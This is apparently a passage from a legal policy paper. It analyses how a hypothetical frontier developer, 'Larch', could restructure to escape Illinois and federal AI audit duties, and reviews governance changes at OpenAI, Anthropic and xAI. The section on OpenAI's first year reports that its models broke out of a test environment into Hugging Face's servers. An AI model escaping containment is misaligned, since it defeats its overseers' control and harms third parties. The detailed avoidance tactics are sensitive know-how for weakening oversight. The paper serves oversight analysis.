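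If control means actual power, an investor's rights matter more than the size of its stake. An investor with 30% of Research probably doesn't control it without special rights, but might if it can also veto the budget, replace the chief executive and block the release of a model. In a joint venture with two equal owners, each can block a decision but neither can make one alone. It is unclear whether either text would treat both owners as controlling the venture.

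If a foundation held the votes in both Research and Sales, it would control both, so they would still be linked. The link might be broken if the foundation held only Research and its trustees chose their own successors, with no role for Sales or its owners.

Suppose Larch's shareholders transfer Research to such a foundation, and Research licenses its models to Sales for $400 million a year. Research is now below the Illinois revenue threshold and needs no audit there. Its royalties total $1.2 billion over 36 months, far short of the $5 billion in revenue required for the top federal tier, but its royalties and spending together are enough for the lower one. The federal bill would therefore still require Research to have a compliance auditor, but no longer an IVO.

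But Research spends about $4 billion a year, so it must find another $3.6 billion. Higher royalties from Sales would count as revenue. If Sales invests the money instead, it will want influence over how Research spends it, and enough influence amounts to control. Without any influence, Sales would be putting billions of dollars into a company it can't direct. Outside investors could provide the funding, but they would have to accept that Sales earns most of the money from Research's models.

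The Illinois text also refers to persons "acting in concert," which might make Research and Sales a single developer even without common control. A broad reading would treat each AI company and its cloud supplier as a single developer, so a court would probably look for a shared plan to train the model. A licensee that specifies and pays for the training could be part of such a plan, but an ordinary customer would not be. The House bill has no equivalent phrase outside its provisions on emergency orders.

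This move probably works under both texts if Research and Sales really have separate owners, though a company with substantial royalties would still need the federal audit. The result is uncertain if contracts still let Sales influence what Research does.

### Having little or no revenue

A developer that spent $12 billion over 36 months but had no revenue would fall into neither federal tier, because a developer has to pass "both" a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. Illinois would not require an audit either, because it measures a developer's size only by revenue.

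Such a developer would still have the basic federal duties, including reporting incidents and publishing a report on each model it released. It would not need a framework, an auditor, an IVO or a registration, and would not have to send the government regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. If it released no models, it would have no model reports to publish, so the government might hear from it only after an incident.

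Two reasons for a revenue threshold apply poorly here. The first is that it spares universities, charities and young companies a cost they may be unable to afford, but a laboratory that can spend $12 billion can pay an auditor. The second is that revenue is a rough measure of how many people use a product, but some of the risks the bill covers, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over it, can arise before anyone buys anything. A laboratory that uses its models mainly to build better ones might also have commercial reasons to delay selling them.

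Larch couldn't use this gap without giving up $3 billion a year in sales, but a developer close to a revenue threshold has cheaper options. The House bill counts spending regardless of how a company accounts for it, but neither that bill nor Illinois has a matching rule for revenue. Suppose customers pay $700 million a year for a developer's models through a cloud company that keeps 30%. Illinois would require an auditor if the developer recorded the full $700 million as revenue, but not if it recorded only its own $490 million share.

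The word "gross" suggests the larger figure, but under accounting rules the choice depends largely on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. The developer might therefore be able to lower its revenue by rewriting its contract with the cloud company, while the same customers keep using the same models.

### Moving the model to a new company

Both texts give a developer 90 days to retain an overseer after it "first qualifies." Even without restructuring, the way each text measures revenue adds to that delay. Suppose a laboratory that has already spent more than $10 billion releases its first product on February 1, 2029, and earns $600 million a month. Illinois uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the laboratory qualifies on January 1, 2030, and has until April 1, 14 months after the release, to retain an auditor. Under the federal bill, revenue is recalculated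 every month. If it were in force, the laboratory would need an auditor by May 30, 2029, and an IVO by January 30, 2030.

A sale of assets can start the count again. Suppose Larch sells its models, contracts and equipment on July 1, 2029, to an independent company with no history, and the staff move too. The buyer immediately starts training its next frontier model, earns $250 million a month and spends $1 billion every three months. If it had bought Larch's shares, it would own a company that still had its past revenue and spending, but in a sale of assets that history stays with the seller.

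| Overseer | Buyer qualifies | Deadline to retain | Delay after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | January 1, 2030 | April 1, 2030 | 9 months |
| Federal auditor | October 1, 2029 | December 30, 2029 | 6 months |
| IVO | January 1, 2032 | March 31, 2032 | 33 months |

The IVO takes so long because the buyer needs 30 months to spend $10 billion. The wait might be shorter if the purchase price counts toward that total. The federal bill counts amounts "attributable to" AI development, and a court could include what the buyer paid for a trained model, but the wording is unclear on this.

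A buyer that never trains a model might not be a developer. Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, and the federal definition is similar. A company that bought Larch's finished model and only ran it would not fit that wording. Yew and colleagues describe a related tactic in Europe, where a company that substantially modifies certain AI systems can take on the original provider's duties. To avoid those duties, the company might steer the system with written prompts instead of retraining it, and argue that it had not modified it.

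Neither text mentions successors in its audit provisions. The omission looks deliberate in the House bill, because its emergency orders bind a developer's "successors and assigns" and its registration rules refer to a "predecessor." Under general American law, a company that buys another's assets doesn't usually take on the seller's obligations. Courts make exceptions, for instance if the buyer is merely the old company under a new name. Those exceptions developed mainly for debts and injury claims, so a court would have to extend them to cover a duty to hire an auditor.

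If Larch's owners also controlled the buyer, the affiliate rules would count Larch's past revenue and spending toward the buyer's totals. The buyer would qualify as soon as it was a frontier developer, but as a new company it could claim another 90 days. In theory, Larch could start each new model in a new subsidiary and move the work again before the 90 days ran out. A court is unlikely to accept that, and Illinois could treat all the subsidiaries as one group that had qualified years earlier. The original company would also keep its duties under the federal bill, because the bill covers any entity that "has trained" a frontier model.

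The authorities would at least learn of a transfer. Both texts require a registered developer to renew its registration when a frontier model changes owners. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. That would help the authorities see whether the old company's owners are also behind the new one, but it wouldn't let them make the new company hire an auditor sooner.

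### Training abroad or keeping the model in-house

Training its models in a foreign data center would change little by itself for Larch, because the Illinois definition of a frontier developer has no geographic limit and the House bill covers foreign commerce. A state still needs some connection to the conduct it regulates. The Illinois registration rule includes one in the words "in whole or in part in this State." The audit section has no such words, but a court would probably look for a similar connection.

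Having customers in Illinois would probably be enough for the state's rules to apply to a developer. Yew and colleagues describe a case under Illinois's biometric data law in which Google argued that the relevant work had taken place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address. The decision wasn't a final ruling and didn't concern AI audits, but it suggests that the location of servers is a weak defense.

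Refusing to serve Illinois would be a stronger defense, but expensive. About 4% of Americans live there, so if all of Larch's sales were in the United States and were proportional to population, it would lose roughly $120 million a year. It would also have to stop its business customers from offering products built on its models to people in Illinois. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers to operate in California, New York and Illinois as well as nationwide, which makes the three states' laws a national standard in practice.

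Keeping a model in-house doesn't help Larch either. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, whether or not it releases it. The Illinois framework has to cover the risks of internal use, and so would an IVO's assessment. Larch would still qualify if it or an affiliate earned enough from other sources, including older models, so keeping a model in-house helps only a developer with too little revenue to qualify.

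### Dividing the training among companies

Suppose an unrelated company, Birch, trains a base model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations. It sells the model to a third company, Cedar, which adds 0.7 × 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning. Neither company used more than 10^26 operations, but training the finished model took 1.5 × 10^26.

Illinois and the House bill both count the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." They don't require the same company to have done both, so Cedar's model is probably a frontier model and Cedar is probably its developer. Birch is in a better position, because the model it sold was below the threshold. The authorities could argue that Birch "initiated" the training of a frontier model, but they would probably have to show that it knew of Cedar's plans.

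Cedar's best reply is that a frontier developer must train a frontier model "using" the required computing power, and Cedar used only 0.7 × 10^26. If Birch's work counted towards Cedar's total, a start-up that downloaded a freely available frontier model and adapted it with a tiny amount of computing would also become a frontier developer, and would have to publish a report when it released the result. A judge who thought this excessive might count only a company's own work, and Birch and Cedar would then both fall outside the rules. The move probably fails for Cedar, but less clearly than a change of corporate form does.

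The June draft was easier to avoid this way because it counted only modifications that "the developer of such model applies to such model," which made it harder to add Cedar's work to Birch's. The July bill uses nearly the same wording as Illinois's.

Yew and colleagues suggest other ways to stay under a computing threshold, which they call "FLOP-gaming" (a FLOP is a floating-point operation). A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, and get nearly the same performance with much less computing. Neither American definition clearly counts the large model's computing toward the small model's total. A developer can also spread training over many machines controlled by different parties, which makes the total hard to measure and gives the developer an excuse for not knowing it.

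None of this would help Larch under the federal bill, because it has already trained a model above the threshold. Illinois uses the present tense, "trains," so a company that had stopped training frontier models might argue that it was no longer a developer. Distillation could still reduce what Larch's auditor looks at. If Larch kept a large model for internal use and sold only a distilled version below 10^26 operations, its framework would have to cover the large model but not necessarily the distilled model its customers used.

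### Which moves count as avoision

Yew and colleagues sort avoision into three tiers. A company can try to stay outside a law's scope, fit itself into an exemption, or remain covered but in a category with lighter duties. In their historical example of the first tier, some seed producers responded to Europe's new rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

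Exemptions matter less in the American texts than in the EU act. The act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and Yew and colleagues note that this exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. Neither American text exempts research or freely available models from its audit duty, but for a laboratory that sells nothing, the revenue thresholds have much the same effect as a research exemption.

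| Move | Tier | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Main cost to Larch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change corporate form | Scope | Fails | Fails | Legal fees and investors' consent |
| Split under one owner | Category | Fails | Probably fails | Internal reorganization |
| Split under different owners | Category | Works if the separation is real | Removes the IVO, and the auditor too if revenue is low enough | Tax and loss of control |
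| Have no revenue | Category | Works | Works | All of its sales |
| Sell the assets to a new, independent company | Category | Delays the auditor | Delays the auditor, and the IVO for much longer | Tax and loss of the business |
| Train abroad | Scope | Fails while it serves Illinois | Fails while it serves the United States | New data centers |
| Keep models in-house | Scope | Fails while it has enough revenue | Fails while it has enough revenue | Sales of the new models |
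| Divide the training | Scope | Probably fails, and comes too late if Larch keeps training frontier models | Probably fails, and comes too late for Larch | Dependence on another company |

Most of the moves that work are in the category tier, where the company remains a frontier developer with some duties but has a weaker overseer or none. Not all of them are avoision. A laboratory with no revenue because its product isn't ready hasn't arranged anything to defeat the law, even though the public gets no more oversight than if it had. Whether a move meets Yew and colleagues' other condition, that the conduct make economic sense, depends on what it would cost.

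### The cost of restructuring against the cost of oversight

Nobody yet knows what a required frontier audit will cost. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU act could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. The percentage is weak evidence of what Larch would pay, because Larch spends $4 billion a year and the estimates seem to come from much smaller projects. If both described the same project, developing it would have cost about €2.4 million. For Larch, 17% would be about $2 billion over three years, which would be enough to make avoidance tempting.

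Suppose Larch's auditor and IVO together cost $50 million a year, which is a high estimate and about 1.7% of its revenue. Selling Research to escape them would cost far more. If Research were worth $40 billion and Larch's investment in it for tax purposes were $5 billion, the 21% federal corporate tax on the gain would be $7.35 billion, enough to pay for the auditor and the IVO for 147 years.

Larch might avoid the tax by spinning Research off, which means giving shares in it directly to Larch's own shareholders. A spin-off is normally tax-free only if each business has operated for at least five years, and many AI developers are too young. The same people would also own both companies at first, so the two would still be affiliates if the founders held most of the votes in each. But if both businesses were old enough and thousands of investors held the shares, with none of them dominant,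 the spin-off could end common control without a large tax bill.

Other drawbacks of restructuring are harder to estimate in dollars. Investors may have a right to vote on a sale, and contracts for computing power, data and software often forbid a transfer without the other side's consent, which gives suppliers and customers a chance to ask for better terms. The federal top tier also has so few companies that regulators, journalists and customers would notice if one of them broke itself up shortly before its first assessment. Lawmakers could then change the definition to cover Larch after it had already paid to restructure.

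Audit fees alone would almost never justify a major restructuring, but an unfavorable report could cost a company much more. Larch earns $250 million a month, so it could lose $500 million if such a report led it to withdraw its models for two months. That is still much less than the tax on a sale, but a company that expected long or repeated interruptions might find restructuring worthwhile. As with Chapter X, a company has more reason to avoid a more demanding overseer, so a developer would pay more to avoid an IVO than an Illinois auditor.

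The incentive to restructure is otherwise much weaker than it was for managers who filed under Chapter XI to keep their jobs. Larch's managers keep their jobs whether or not the company gets an auditor, and most of the changes that would take it outside the rules require them or the owners to give up control of something valuable.

A developer is more likely to choose a structure that avoids the rules when doing so is cheap. Founders who put research and sales under separate owners at the start have no large gain to pay tax on and few contracts to renegotiate. A developer just above a revenue threshold can change its agreement with a cloud company to get below it. A company already planning a merger, a sale or a stock market listing pays only the extra cost of a version that avoids the rules. If Larch had already decided to sell its business, the choice between selling shares and selling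 assets might depend on tax and liabilities, and a 33-month delay before the next IVO would be another reason to sell the assets.

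## Trustees and foundations inside AI companies, and what restructuring did to them

An overseer that exists only in a company's charter can disappear when the charter changes, unlike an audit required by law. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all changed their legal structure since 2024. OpenAI started with a nonprofit in full control, Anthropic with a trust that elects directors, and xAI with only a stated public purpose. Only OpenAI had to satisfy public officials who could challenge the change in court, and their objections changed the result.

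### OpenAI's nonprofit and the plan to end its control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary's management. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that opposed the restructuring, OpenAI capped investors' profits and promised everything above the cap to the nonprofit. Under the same terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI.

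On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit was a stronger overseer than anything in the Illinois act, because its board had the legal right to remove management. The board used that right in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. But it could not make the staff stay, and nearly all of them threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

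In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a charity working on health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. Press reports valued its planned stake at about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation, but 9% of the valuation it was seeking from investors by January 2025.

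OpenAI dropped this plan in May 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the revised plan, which took effect that October, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the new public benefit corporation.

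The Foundation also received shares then worth $130 billion, about 26% of the company, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. By the end of 2025 the shares and warrant together were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

### Why two attorneys general had a say

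Charitable assets stay bound to their purpose no matter which entity holds them. A charity can sell what it owns, but it must get a fair price and spend the money on its purpose. If investors want to turn a nonprofit hospital worth $800 million into an ordinary company, roughly that amount has to go to a charity with similar aims.

This happened repeatedly in the 1990s, when nonprofit health care providers in California converted into for-profit companies. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* cites the California Wellness Foundation, which began with charitable assets transferred from the insurer HealthNet.

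A charity has no shareholders who could sue directors for giving its property away, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue. State law therefore makes the attorney general responsible for suing. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general has authority under a charitable trust statute that also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI could not have escaped California's review by reincorporating in a third state, because its offices and much of its property would still have been in San Francisco.

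Delaware opened its review in October 2024 after news reports about the conversion, and hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser. California asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders asked California, in a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, to have OpenAI's charitable assets go to independent nonprofits. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI said the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

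The attorneys general left the assets with OpenAI's own nonprofit and bargained over how much control it would keep. Each agreed not to object to the result, meaning they would not take OpenAI to court, but neither formally approved it. The possibility of a lawsuit was enough to make the company negotiate for months.

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, did go to court but had less effect. He sued for $150 billion, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that a federal jury rejected the case because he had sued too late. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether the restructuring was proper.

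### The conditions and who enforces them

OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025) the day before the deal closed, and Delaware secured nearly the same terms. The table lists the conditions that matter most for oversight, each with its main limit.

| Condition | Main limit |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | Lasts only while the Foundation holds its special Class N shares, which its board may choose to give up |
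| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Doesn't cover other subjects, such as lobbying |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | OpenAI has not published the documents that define the committee's powers |
| The committee's chair and, within a year, one more Foundation director must stay off the company's board | All the other Foundation directors may sit on both boards |
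| Most of the company's directors must be independent | The company's board decides who counts as independent |
| The Foundation must approve any sale of material assets, change of mission or new class of voting shares, with an exception for some acquisitions | Depends on a Foundation board made up mostly of the company's own directors |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a cut in its own rights or a move out of state | Gives the state time to sue, but no veto |

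The committee can stop a release by itself, which neither an Illinois auditor nor an IVO could do. Few developers have put a similar power in writing. Stelling and colleagues examined companies' safety policies and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto over significant steps such as pausing development.

The San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute over the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. The attorney general's office can hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review a transaction that requires notice. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the office every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. But the memorandum includes no fines, and it binds only OpenAI and the state,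 so an employee or customer who thought OpenAI had broken it would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

The notice requirement may also leave a gap. If the company sold its models and equipment to a new owner, as Larch did in the example above, the Foundation would have to approve the sale. But the sale would not require 21 days' notice to California unless it also amounted to a change of control, and no clause binds the buyer. General charity law might still give the state grounds to intervene, since the Foundation would be agreeing to dispose of something it holds for charity.

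### What critics say was lost

Not For Private Gain judged the outcome of OpenAI's restructuring much better than the December 2024 plan but worse than the structure it replaced. The nonprofit used to control all of the company's management but now controls only safety decisions and board appointments. It gave up its right to profits above the cap and has no special authority over any AGI that OpenAI builds. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the new terms, Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

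The other shareholders also gained a way to remove directors they consider too attached to the mission. Removal requires a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes match ownership, everyone except the Foundation holds 74%, so about nine-tenths of those votes would have to favor removal. Only the Foundation could then fill the empty seats. The power is therefore hard to use, but a director who knows about it may still hesitate before putting safety ahead of revenue.

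A bigger problem is that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same board. At first, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's main power over the company is to dismiss its directors, so most of the Foundation's board would be voting on whether to dismiss themselves. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

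The warrant creates a further conflict of interest. The safety committee is a committee of the Foundation, which the warrant rewards for fast growth even when a delay might be better for the public.

The restructuring's effect on state supervision is harder to judge. The attorneys general oversee nonprofits, and this nonprofit now controls less of the business, so they have less to oversee. But they also now have a signed agreement, regular meetings and a right to notice, none of which existed before 2025.

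### The first year under the agreement

Some later evidence counts against Weissman's view. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging, though the testimony it quotes does not give dates or reasons for the delays.

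The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a harder test. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the platform's servers, and a week passed before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. One of the models had never been released. A committee that mainly reviews models before release would not have caught this, although its mandate also covers how OpenAI develops models. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

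The committee's members are part-time directors, and nothing public suggests they have their own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." His description is hard to reconcile with an agreement that makes the nonprofit responsible for overseeing safety.

Not For Private Gain also reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026. It confirmed that OpenAI had kept five and presumed it had kept another eight. It thought OpenAI might have broken three: to consider only the mission on safety matters, to give the nonprofit enough resources, and to have an independent majority on the company's board. The coalition is an interested party, but its uncertainty shows that outsiders can't check most of the agreement. The meetings are private, and OpenAI has not published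 the supporting contracts.

That September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He also joined the safety committee, and he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment by campaigners, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Two of those nine, who joined in July, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. The company's own board decides whether such ties matter, whereas a judge would have decided in a Chapter X case.

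In November 2026 California sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws apply to any business, so the state could have brought much the same case against a developer that had never been a nonprofit. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, which suggests that the office had not learned all it wanted to know from regular meetings. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and worked constructively with the office, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

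OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The Economic Security Project says a coalition has asked California to revisit the agreement before then, with an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether its board is independent enough. If the offering weakened the Foundation's Class N rights, it would require the Foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to California.

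### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company in 2021. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation and has never been a charity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, oversees it. The Trust is meant to have five members with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. When Anthropic first described the Trust publicly in 2023, trustees served one-year terms and elected their own successors. Having trustees elect their successors keeps management from choosing them directly, although the company picked the first trustees.

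On October 26, 2026, Anthropic sent the SEC its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing creates five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes what each class can do.

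| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors whom the Trust does not elect |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

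On a board of seven, for example, the Trust would choose four directors. The founders, with 50.1% of the remaining votes, could choose the other three, so public investors could not elect anyone the founders opposed.

Anthropic's Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or stop a model. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Those directors would owe their duties to the company, not to the Trust, and would have to consider shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power over releases, and the company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' interests on safety matters. Anthropic's trustees, however, are more clearly separate from the people they oversee, because they don't also serve as company directors.

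### How the Trust's powers can change

Anthropic has always kept a way to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. In 2023 it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could do so, and described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. The Class T share still has its own conditions for amendment after the public offering, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

In his commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees vote on such matters through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If Mowshowitz is right, the people the Trust is supposed to check can together set it aside. They might find it hard to agree, because staff joined partly for the company's mission. But OpenAI's employees quickly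 united behind management when the board turned against it in 2023.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and if they can't reach a majority, it generally follows the votes of the Class A shareholders. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further period of 450 days begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment and the founders' control ends. The Trust would keep its seats, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other directors. The board would then also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so an outsider who bought a large stake could not replace all the directors in one vote.

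Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the trustees themselves. He thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and that it will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. A trust that can elect most of the board still constrains the company today, but trustees who lack technical knowledge would have to rely on management to tell them when something is wrong.

Anthropic declined to comment on these arrangements when Reuters asked. In its filing, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, and warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price. The argument is that shareholders who want quick returns are the larger danger, and that founders with secure control can resist them. This is plausible, but the structure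 gives no protection if the founders make the mistake themselves.

The filing also covers the possibility that someone not committed to the mission obtains the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty in a public benefit corporation, and the founders hold the most votes.

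### The exemption for controlled companies

American stock exchanges normally require a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and to leave executive pay and board nominations to those directors. A "controlled company", in which one person, group or organization holds more than half the votes for directors, can skip those rules, but its audit committee must still be independent.

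The Trust is meant to be independent of management, but its power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from a rule meant to keep managers out of choosing directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a founder and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles nominations and governance. The practical effect is limited as long as the Trust makes its own choices for the majority of board seats it controls.

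The exemption exists because a controlling owner usually has a lot of money at stake and can protect its own interests. That reasoning applies poorly to the Trust, which has no economic interest in Anthropic and whose trustees may have fewer resources than an ordinary controlling shareholder.

OpenAI would probably qualify too if it listed its shares while the Foundation kept the sole right to appoint directors. But the exemption would be of little use to it, because its agreement with California separately requires a majority of independent directors and independent committees for audit, pay and nominations.

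### xAI and SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed the company had given up this status by May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission.

xAI lost little independent oversight when it dropped its benefit status, because it had little before. That status required directors to consider a public purpose, but it gave no outsider a seat on the board or a right to inspect anything. The company's own shareholders could enforce the duty or vote to end it.

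Reuters reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, has since absorbed xAI into a unit that also includes the social network X. SpaceX's 2026 public share offering concentrated power in Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times. SpaceX could also claim the controlled-company exemption if Musk holds more than half the votes for its directors.

However, the merger made it more likely that the law will require an audit. SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year from launches and satellite internet service, and Illinois will count that revenue toward its audit threshold for any company in the group that trains a frontier model, even if the group's AI products sell badly.

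### Who could have stopped each change

| | OpenAI, 2024–25 | Anthropic, 2026 | xAI, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer before | Nonprofit with control of management | Trust with power to elect directors | None, only a stated public purpose |
| Change | Became a public benefit corporation with outside shareholders | Created a founders' share and four other classes, then went public | Dropped benefit status, then joined SpaceX |
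| Overseer after | Nonprofit with control of safety decisions and board appointments | Trust that elects a majority of the board | None created by charter |
| Could an outsider stop it? | Yes, two attorneys general could sue | No public official could on oversight grounds, though the Trust's directors might have refused | No, except on unrelated grounds such as competition law |

OpenAI originally wanted to end its nonprofit's control of the company completely. The nonprofit kept some control because two attorneys general had the legal standing to challenge the change and the staff to spend a year on the case. Without them, OpenAI would probably have ended that control entirely, although public criticism and Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on the company.

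At Anthropic, the Trust survived because the founders wanted to keep it. The SEC reviews whether a company has disclosed its structure properly, not whether the structure is good. A Delaware board must approve a charter change before shareholders can vote on it, so directors chosen by the Trust could have blocked the new share classes if they already held a majority. That internal check would have depended on directors voting against the founders shortly before one of the largest public offerings in history.

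We can't tell from three cases how often restructuring weakens an overseer. These companies are famous and unusually well documented in filings and lawsuits, whereas a smaller developer could drop a commitment without anyone noticing. Even xAI's change took more than a year to reach the press. The cases also aren't independent, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which Musk helped found. Developers such as Google and Meta never gave a trust or a foundation power over their boards, so they had no such overseer to lose. A fair count would have to include every developer that created such an overseer and follow each through later financing, mergers and stock market listings.

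OpenAI's case may also be hard to repeat. The attorneys general could intervene because charity law attaches duties to assets, and OpenAI held charitable assets only because it had started as a nonprofit and then grown into one of the world's most valuable companies. An attorney general would not have the same grounds to object if a developer founded as an ordinary business or a public benefit corporation rewrote its charter. Lawmakers could, however, write an AI statute that attaches duties to assets in the same way.

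## Voluntary auditors as a substitute for required ones

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust hold their powers under company charters. An outside auditor needs only a contract, and the White House accord of September 2026 calls on six AI companies to sign one. A voluntary auditor can satisfy a legal duty to be audited if the law accepts the auditor a company already has, or replace that duty if the law accepts the voluntary arrangement instead. Voluntary audits can also delay the duty if legislators conclude they need not act, or prepare for it by giving auditors practice before the law requires audits. So far, their main effect has been preparation. No voluntary arrangement yet satisfies or replaces a legal duty, and it is hard to tell whether any has delayed one.

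### The accord's text and its deadlines

President Trump signed the accord on September 29 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page text describes "four layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes almost in full. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities and for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives both reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found.

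According to Eastland, the accord suggests only that companies "should" do these things. Near the end, the signatories were firmer, writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it, and that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The document has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord leaves out most of what would make an audit credible. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no test of independence, no qualifications for auditors, no methods and no requirement to publish anything. No agency supervises the companies, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty.

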